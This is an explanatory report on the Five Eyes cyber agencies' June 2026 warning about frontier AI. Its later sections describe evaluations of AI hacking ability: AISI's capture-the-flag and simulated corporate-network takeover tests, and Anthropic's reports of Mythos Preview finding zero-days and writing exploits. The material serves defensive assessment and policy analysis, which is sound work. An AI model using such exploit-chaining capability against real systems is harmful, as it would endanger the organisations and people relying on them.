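# The Five Eyes cyber agencies' June 2026 warning about frontier AI

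## Who issued the warning, and what background does it assume?

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six government cyber security agencies signed a three-page statement titled "The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now". The agencies belong to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) predicted that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would transform attack and defence in computer security. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," and called on boards and executives to prepare.

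### The Five Eyes and their cyber security agencies

The Five Eyes partnership began with signals intelligence, the interception of other countries' communications. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy each built their own ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the US National Security Agency's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. On 5 March 1946, the United States and Britain signed the agreement that is still the basis of the partnership. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the agency's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

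"Spy alliance", the term used in Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* (2026), is therefore a fair name for the partnership, but it fits the statement's signatories less well. A signals intelligence service collects foreign secrets, while a cyber security agency publishes warnings, advises organisations on protecting their networks, and helps those that have come under attack. The two are easy to confuse because five of the six signatories do this defensive work from inside a signals intelligence body. The exception is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

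| Signatory | Post | Parent body |
|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Crowe | Head, Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
| Rajiv Gupta | Head, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment |
| Catriona Robinson | Head, National Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau |
| Richard Horne | Chief executive, National Cyber Security Centre, UK | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) |
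| Nick Andersen | Acting director, CISA | Department of Homeland Security |
| David Imbordino | Director, Cybersecurity Directorate | NSA |

People who work alongside an intelligence service may know things about attackers that they cannot publish, and outside readers weighing the warning cannot tell whether they do.

The United States had two signatories because it divides cyber defence between two agencies. CISA helps defend government agencies and critical infrastructure such as power and water. The NSA's directorate protects the Defense Department, the defence industry and "national security systems", according to *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024). These systems are the government networks that carry classified or military information. Imbordino is also deputy national manager for these systems, according to INSA's biography, *David Imbordino*.

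Both Americans signed at an unsettled time for their agencies. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* and Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) reported that Imbordino had only just moved from acting to permanent head of the directorate, whose previous chief had retired about a year before. The NSA had gone almost a year without settled leadership and had lost thousands of career staff. President Trump had also called off an executive order, hours before the signing, that would have put the NSA in charge of classified evaluations of frontier AI models.

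Andersen was only an acting director, having taken over in late February 2026 when the government moved his predecessor, Madhu Gottumukkala, to another job, according to *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (Axios, 2026). Congress was then reconsidering Sean Plankey for the permanent post. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reported that by early November Andersen was still acting director and close to the time limit on the role, with no sign of a nominee. Later that month, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir. *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump's latest CISA nominee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that people in the industry were asking whether LoSapio would keep Andersen on.

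### Whom the agencies can compel

All six agencies can only advise ordinary companies. CISA comes closest to having a power of command, which it used twelve days before the statement. On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal agencies to deal quickly with their most dangerous vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its set-up that an attacker can use). CISA cut the deadline for serious cases to three days and cited AI as a reason, as Satter (2026) reported in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*.

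The order covers the information systems of civilian agencies in the executive branch. It does not apply to their contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with the firms that run or support those systems, as the law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The order does not bind organizations such as banks and hospital chains, but Andersen said that CISA "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions", according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

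Elsewhere the power to give orders lies mostly with ministers and regulators. Canada had just extended that power through Bill C-8, which the Government of Canada (2026) announced on 16 June had received Royal Assent. The law lets the government compel action against threats to the telecommunications system. It will also require, in stages, designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport to protect their critical systems. Gupta's centre remains the country's technical authority and adviser, but it cannot compel organisations to act. Two days after the statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) was "urging" them to act and asking them to report incidents.

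Australia has a stronger power for serious incidents at critical infrastructure companies. The Minister for Home Affairs can authorise the department's secretary to gather information or direct certain actions. If the prime minister and the defence minister agree, government agencies may also step in to protect the network themselves. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre calls this a last resort in *Government Assistance*. Crowe's centre could end up doing such work, but Crowe would not make the decision.

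Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supplies advice and tools, while regulators enforce the rules. When ministers set out proposals for a tougher cyber law, Ellison (2025), the centre's director of national resilience, encouraged the organisations likely to be affected to read them. New Zealand's centre also describes its job as giving advice and guidance. Robinson added in NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026) that the centre was using frontier models itself and working with their makers to understand the risks.

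### How a flaw becomes a breach

The signatories assumed that readers knew many technical terms, most of which can be explained with an invented example. Suppose a software company sells a program that lets employees log in to their firm's network from home, and a programmer has made a mistake in the code that checks passwords. The mistake is a vulnerability, and it may go unnoticed for years.

Finding a mistake in software traditionally took a patient specialist, who read the code or fed the program odd inputs until it misbehaved. An AI model that reads code well can do much of this searching faster for anyone who runs it. If the software company uses it first, the mistake may never reach a customer, which is why the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants AI built into software development. A flaw that an attacker finds first is a zero-day vulnerability, meaning that the maker has no fix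 yet, usually because it does not know the flaw exists.

An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit to get in, which is code or a method that uses the vulnerability to make a system do what its owner does not want. Often the attacker has to combine several flaws. The Canadian centre lists this "vulnerability chaining" among the things attackers already use AI for, and adds that AI makes sophisticated attacks easier for less skilled people. Defenders can also use AI to attack their own systems and learn which flaws are dangerous in practice.

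Eventually the maker learns of the mistake and issues a patch, a software update that removes it. AI can help to write and test the patch. But once the patch is published, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Customers who have not installed the update are then exposed to a flaw that is no longer secret. CISA warned in its June notice that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. The Canadian centre described defenders' time to respond as falling from "days or weeks to hours" in some cases.

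The last step is installing the patch, which many organisations are slow to do. A factory may have to stop a production line to update the computer that controls it. A hospital may depend on a legacy system, an old system still in use that often no longer gets patches from its maker. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as relayed by the security company Tenable, in 2024 organisations fully fixed 38% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and in 2025 the share fell.

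AI can also help defenders install updates by finding the machines that need them and ranking the most urgent, but it cannot approve a shutdown or pay for a replacement. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as it is ready, while defenders have to wait for a maintenance window to install a patch, however quickly it was written. This delay is the best reason to think AI could favour attackers for a while, even if both sides have equally good models.

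The firm in the story could have prepared in three ways. It could have reduced its attack surface, all the points where an outsider could try to enter, by taking the login page off the open internet. It could have built defence in depth, several independent layers of protection, so that an intruder who got past the password check would meet another barrier before reaching the payroll. And it could have rehearsed how to keep operating during an attack and recover from it, an ability the agencies call cyber resilience. None of these measures requires knowing about the flaw in advance, so they are most useful against zero-day vulnerabilities.

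### Was the statement rare?

Joint publications from these agencies are not rare, although The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* called the warning a "rare joint statement" and The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI* called it a "rare joint warning". The same six agencies had issued joint guidance seven weeks earlier, and the law firm Alston & Bird described such guidance as part of what they do.

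That document, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", covers AI systems that carry out complex tasks with considerable autonomy. The six agencies wrote it together (NCSC-NZ, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*). NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) described it as the allies' first joint guidance on securing such systems. The advice itself was familiar in form. The agencies advised organisations to deny AI agents broad access to sensitive data, to model the threats against them and to monitor them continuously, all of which a security team could start work on without involving the board.

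Six named officials wrote the June statement "as the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies" and addressed it to boards and executives. They described cyber risk as "a core business risk and leadership responsibility" and appealed to market confidence, long-term value and investor trust. They asked leaders to give their security chiefs "authority and resources", and conceded that the practical steps they recommended "are not new".

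Addressing company directors makes sense for agencies that mostly cannot give orders. A security team usually knows that it should patch faster but lacks the money or the permission to interrupt the business, and a board can grant both. The Canadian centre made the same point two days later when it asked for "sustained leadership attention, not just IT action". So "rare" is defensible if it refers to agency heads jointly addressing company directors, but it is still an impression, because one comparison with a technical guide cannot show how often the heads had signed something together before.

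### April to 22 June 2026

The statement came at the end of an eventful eleven weeks.

- In April the US company Anthropic said that its Mythos models, the first of them Claude Mythos Preview, had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, as Dawn recalled in its report on the statement.
- On 1 May the six agencies' guidance on agentic AI came out.
- On 9 June Anthropic released two further models, Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders and the more restricted Claude Fable 5 for the public.
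- On 10 June CISA issued its directive on faster patching.
- On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either new model, and Anthropic suspended access to both.
- On 16 June Canada announced that Bill C-8 had become law.
- On 22 June the six heads published the statement. It was already 23 June in New Zealand, and Robinson's centre released it under that date.

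## What does the statement say, and what does it leave out?

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is about 700 words long, plus the signatures. The NSA posted the same text with American spelling and filed it as news rather than as a "Cybersecurity Advisory", a label it keeps for documents about particular attacks.

### The three pages in order

The first page opens with a call to action. The six agency heads wrote that AI would help defenders "over time" but already "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", which implies that attackers benefit first. Further down the page, they described AI's defensive tools as already powerful, which is not quite consistent with that.

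The next passage made the news. "Frontier AI models are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations," the agency heads wrote, "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities." They went on, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The wording "not in years, but months" is a paraphrase of that sentence.

The wording is vaguer than it looks. The heads did not say who anticipates this or which industry they meant, and AI companies, security firms and the businesses reading the statement could all expect different things.

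They then urged leaders to do four things: assess their risk, readiness and accountability; put basic security controls first; give their security chiefs authority and resources; and stay engaged as threats and guidance change. Only the third necessarily requires a board to give up money or power. The heads warned that organisations that fail to act will face "growing operational and strategic disadvantage".

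The agency heads then briefly say why the matter is urgent. They write that AI is "already here" and that it lowers the barriers for malicious actors and makes attacks faster and more complex.

The first page ends by describing cyber risk as a core business risk. The agency heads write that having security controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. The heading calls for a "whole-of-society response", but the paragraph under it is only about organisations and the people who run them. Five days earlier, in a lecture on 17 June, Richard Horne, one of the signatories, had argued that talk of risk can mislead executives into thinking they can get security under control and stop there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns*. He preferred to call security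 a contest, though he allowed that risk language sometimes helps.

The second page begins with three "core principles". The first is that products should be secure by design and by default, meaning that makers build in protection and ship with the safe settings switched on. The second is defence in depth. The third is a forecast that unknown vulnerabilities, including zero-day vulnerabilities, "will emerge" as AI systems evolve. This could mean that AI systems will have new flaws, or that AI will uncover old flaws in other software. The second reading fits the rest of the text better, but the agency heads did not say which they meant.

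The agency heads next listed five practical actions, from reducing the attack surface to rehearsing for incidents. They then urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, to find flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. But they immediately cautioned that success "will not come from having the most tools", and repeated almost word for word a sentence from the first page about getting the basics right.

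The last page makes another, milder claim about timing, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". A company could accept this without expecting a transformation, and would only have to review its security plans more often.

Several of the agencies used milder language when they wrote separately. Australia's short summary, on the Australian Signals Directorate's Five Eyes cyber security agencies page, includes the line about outdated assumptions but omits the sentence about the timeline. New Zealand's press release and Canada's 24 June follow-up also omit that sentence. None of the three explained why, though all had signed the stronger wording.

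### Which claims were already true?

The agency heads presented some claims as present fact, including that "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached the same view in May 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to study victims, look for vulnerabilities, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and sort through stolen data.

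The heads also said the gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation was shrinking. The NCSC had made a similar point in 2025, but it counted from disclosure, when a flaw becomes public, and found that the gap had already fallen to days. The June 2026 claim is harder to measure because discovery, unlike disclosure, often has no public date. But it also covers the more dangerous cases, including zero-day vulnerabilities, where the discoverer may be the attacker.

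The rest of the statement consists of predictions: frontier AI models will exceed expectations and transform attack and defence, unknown vulnerabilities will emerge, breaches will occur, and organisations that delay will suffer for it. Breaches occur every year, so that prediction was bound to come true. A well-informed security chief would have learned little from any of these except the prediction about frontier models, which gives a timeline of months but is the least detailed.

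### What did the six heads leave out?

The statement names no AI model, AI company or hostile country, and it cites no study, incident or intelligence report. It gives no probability for its forecast and no measure that would show whether the forecast had come true. It creates no legal duty and proposes no rules for the companies that build frontier models, such as tests before release or limits on who may use them.

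The statement names no model, so readers had to work out what the warning was about. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out the omission in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) and addressed it by describing the US export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Privacy, gave a definition that the agency heads had not: the latest generation of models able to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

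Diplomacy may explain the silence about Anthropic, although no signatory has said so. Ten days before the statement, one of the five governments had cut off the other four countries' citizens from Anthropic's two newest models, and all five would have had to approve any sentence about the company. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was more open when it wrote alone two days after the statement, mentioning that it was taking part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest cyber models for defence.

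These agencies do name hostile countries elsewhere. In the 17 June lecture Horne named Russia, China and Iran, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Horne's agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and it believed that about three quarters were linked to states. On 23 July the NSA and its partners blamed "Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors" for a phishing campaign against users of one product, Zimbra Collaboration Suite. Leaving out the countries does little harm in a general warning to company boards, because a firm should patch its login page whoever is trying to get in.

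A more serious omission is that the heads did not warn organisations about the risks of their own AI tools. They encouraged companies to build AI into their security operations without mentioning that attackers can target or manipulate such tools. All six agencies knew this, because they had published guidance on the dangers of AI agents seven weeks earlier. The Canadian centre's follow-up added some warnings that were missing from the joint statement, about staff who use unapproved AI tools, the exposure of sensitive data, and systems that rely on manipulated outputs.

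The statement mentions vendors once, in its final sentence, where the agency heads call on "leaders across industry – including vendors – to act now". They did not say whether they meant companies that sell software, companies that build AI models, or both. The principle of secure design also applies to companies that make products, but almost everything else in the text is for their customers to do. A year earlier, the NCSC warned more directly that AI developers might rush out a product at the expense of security. The six agencies could have recommended rules for those developers, though they had no power to impose them.

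The statement creates no new legal duty, but many existing laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and what counts as reasonable changes with the threat and the tools available. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, argued that AI is moving those "goal posts" and that companies will have a general legal duty to improve their controls. If Hengesbaugh is right, the statement could still matter in a lawsuit, because a company that had ignored a public warning from six agencies would find it harder to argue that its security was reasonable.

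### Can anyone check the forecast?

Critics noted the lack of detail within a day. Satter (2026) called the statement "light on details". Newstalk ZB's *We need to go further* (2026) reported that John Battersby, a security specialist at Massey University in New Zealand, found the warning alarming but undefined. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the agency heads did not "specifically cite secret or classified sources". Much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had argued for months.

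To check a forecast, a reader needs to know what is supposed to happen, by when, and how confident the forecaster is. The agency heads predict a "fundamental" transformation without defining what would count as fundamental, and the baseline is a set of industry expectations that nobody wrote down. After almost any bad year for computer security, the heads could say the forecast had come true and a sceptic could say it had not. The heads also asked boards to reassess "long-standing trade-offs", which is hard to do without some idea of how large or how likely the danger is.

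One of the signatory agencies had shown that it could be more precise.

| Source | What it forecast | Likelihood | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks from start to finish | "Unlikely" | To 2027 |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | "Realistic possibility" | By 2027 |
| Horne's lecture, June 2026 | Attackers using AI against known vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure's legacy technology | "Likely" or "highly likely" | By 2028 |
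| The statement, June 2026 | Frontier AI models exceeding expectations and transforming attack and defence | None given | "Months" |

The British terms come from a government yardstick that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. But "more vulnerable" is hard to measure, and accounts of Horne's lecture differ. RUSI, which hosted it, reported "likely", while Infosecurity Magazine reported "highly likely", which is a separate step on the yardstick. Still, a reader in 2028 could at least ask whether attackers did what Horne's agency expected.

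The best defence of the statement is that the heads were asking executives to act, and an executive does not need a probability table to know that unsupported software is dangerous. The heads may also have had secret evidence, and some of their agencies had access to models that the public did not. According to BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*, the Canadian centre got access to Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in June. The Decoder reported that US intelligence agencies had early access to the company's newest models. According to B2B News (2026), New Zealand's centre also used frontier models and had briefed 300 local security specialists on them.

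Public evidence pointed the same way. In May the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, and two newer models had since exceeded that trend. It described the doubling as a matter of "months, not years".

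This defence works well for most of the advice, because a company that tightens its access controls and rehearses for an attack will have lost little if the forecast turns out to be wrong. It works less well for expensive measures. Replacing a factory's control system years ahead of schedule may make sense if attacks are about to become much worse, but may be a waste if they are not. A board making that choice has to judge whether the forecast is right, and the heads gave it no way to do so.

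Secrecy can explain why the statement cites no intelligence, but not why it gives no probability, because the NCSC publishes likelihoods in assessments that draw on classified intelligence. The agency heads could also have cited public evidence, such as the published results of AISI, which works with the NCSC, without revealing anything secret. The New Zealand NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) contains a slightly more testable prediction than the joint text. In it, Catriona Robinson told organisations to prepare for "a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents", which can be counted, though she gave no figure or date.

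The public evidence supports what the heads say about the direction and speed of change in the models, but it does not fully support their forecast that AI will transform attack and defence in the real world. AISI cautioned that its results could not show when AI would reach any particular level of ability, or how models would perform against real systems with active defences. The heads did not explain how they got from results like these to their forecast.

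## What could AI models do in hacking and defence by June 2026?

Much of the public evidence available on 22 June 2026 concerned one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because the company had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model's hacking abilities. Instead, it gave selected defenders access and let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model. Anthropic's account is much more detailed than AISI's, but AISI had no commercial interest in the model.

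### How a model searches code for flaws

For security work, people run these models as agents, which can use tools, such as a program that runs code, and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a machine isolated from the internet, then asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability.

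The model then works much as a human specialist would. It reads the code and guesses where a programmer may have made a mistake, such as trusting a number that comes from outside the program. It runs the program to test the guess, drops or refines it, and tries again. Finally, it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration that others can repeat. The researchers ran many copies at once on different parts of the program, and had a fresh copy review each report and discard the trivial ones.

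The demonstration matters because language models make things up. Many flaws involve a program reading or writing memory it should not touch, and a standard checking tool catches these errors as they happen. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page lets in someone it should have kept out, nothing crashes, so the person checking has to know what the page was supposed to do.

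Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point, and a defender may even want a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave an example from FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. From the code alone, they might have assumed that a standard protection would block any attack on one flaw. They had to try exploiting the flaw to learn that the protection did not apply there. A defender reports such a result to the software's maker, while an attacker uses it against someone's network.

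Anthropic could not easily have made Mythos Preview good at fixing software without also making it good at hacking. According to the same researchers, the company had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made the model better at writing patches.

Searching for flaws had also become cheap. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan code that departments had already published. The teams found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on model use, not counting the time of the specialists who checked the results. They fixed all the critical weaknesses, and staff already knew about some of the others and had contained them. The teams found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

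There was much less public evidence on the other defensive uses the agency heads urged, such as spotting intruders, although AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* mentioned them too.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

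A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but taking over a company's network means linking dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and gets no further help.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full takeovers |
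|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so within about three months the best result went from half the attack to a full takeover in most attempts. But the average for the first version of Mythos Preview hides uneven results. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, little further than Opus 4.6 usually got.

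Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so AISI expected that an attacker who paid for more tokens would do better.

AISI built a second network, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that this improvement came from a newer version of the same model, without a product launch that an outsider could have noticed.

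These networks were easier targets than real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started inside the network, and getting in is often hard. AISI concluded that, once given access, Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, but that the tests could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

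That is more reassuring for some organisations than for others. A bank whose staff watch its network around the clock has defences that the simulation lacked. Once an intruder is inside, a small firm where nobody reads the logs looks much like the simulation, and there are many more such firms than banks.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. It described agents that lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors. By May, results had overtaken this widely cited judgement, with one model finishing a 32-step sequence in six attempts out of ten. That is still not reliable, but an attacker on an unwatched network can try repeatedly and needs only one success.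 On a watched network, each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

To measure how fast models were improving, AISI used a separate set of short tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI had timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It then calculated the longest task, measured in expert time, that each model could complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes.

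In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing not quite threefold a year. By February its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend and came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limits tokens in this test so tightly that the results understate what models can do. AISI had no harder tasks to set, so it could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

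The top of the curve rests on only six long tasks, and the human times for them are the least certain. The overall growth rate looks more reliable. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI on software engineering, implied 4.2 months for that broader skill. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These groups used different tasks and their estimates are within two months of each other, so the growth is unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's test.

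### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on software that people use, whereas AISI had built its own targets and planted the flaws in them. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and had written exploits for many of them.

The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash any machine that answered a network connection. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

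A flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which shows that reading code can reveal flaws that random testing misses. But Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into an attack.

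The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw was far more serious because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working exploit in several hours, with no human help after the first request.

Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in its ability to develop exploits. Anthropic's researchers gave both models a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried in testing by the model's ability to both build the pieces of an attack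 and join them into a complete chain.

The company also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, and the model picked out 40 as promising. It then wrote exploits for more than half of those. Each exploit would give an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. Developers had already patched all these flaws, but Xiao, Abbott and colleagues argued in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that such flaws are in some ways more dangerous than zero-day vulnerabilities, because the patch reveals them. This is probably the most worrying of Anthropic's results for a hospital or factory that updates slowly, since attackers would not need to discover a flaw themselves.

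Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. It found many flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's defence in depth. The model succeeded only when it already had access to the machine, where it could chain two, three or four flaws together. It also found a flaw in the software that separates customers from one another on shared cloud computers, but could not build a working exploit for it.

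This is decent evidence for the statement's advice about layered protection. But the same researchers expected models to weaken protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious work quickly. They expected hard barriers to keep their value.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found, and publishing the rest would have revealed them to attackers. The company published digital fingerprints of its unreleased reports so that people can later confirm it had them at the time, but a reader in June cannot tell from the fingerprints how serious the unpublished flaws were.

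### Finding flaws or exploiting them?

Some security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence eleven days before the statement. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) came to different answers for the two halves of the job.

To measure how well models write exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Even three months would be a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. People who had called the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

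Epoch was unsure whether the newer model was better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the rise, but Anthropic had also just offered up to $100 million of free use for finding flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

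Some direct evidence supported that view. The volunteers who maintain curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went deeper than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a huge program. The British officials who ran the government trial concluded that how a team set up its search mattered more than which of the leading models it used.

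The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". That is too strong, because Epoch credited Mythos with fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, and both save human effort, which is now scarce. His objection also doesn't apply to exploits, where the evidence for a jump was good.

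The difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters for the agencies' statement. If models already on sale to the public could find plenty of flaws, Mythos Preview mostly added the ability to use those flaws to break in. Defenders get some use from that ability when sorting and checking flaws, but attackers need it.

Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, was only modestly better. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model.

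### Project Glasswing and the patching queue

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview. It gave eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations access to the model so they could check their own software. Anthropic reasoned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, so defenders should use the time before then to repair the most important code.

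On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Models that anyone can download and run were not far behind either. AISI put one of them four to seven months behind the leaders.

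Anthropic reported in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It did not say how many had been independently confirmed or patched. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Those fixes reached users, so at least that part of the total can be checked.

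Anthropic was more open about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, at 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
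| Patched | 75 |

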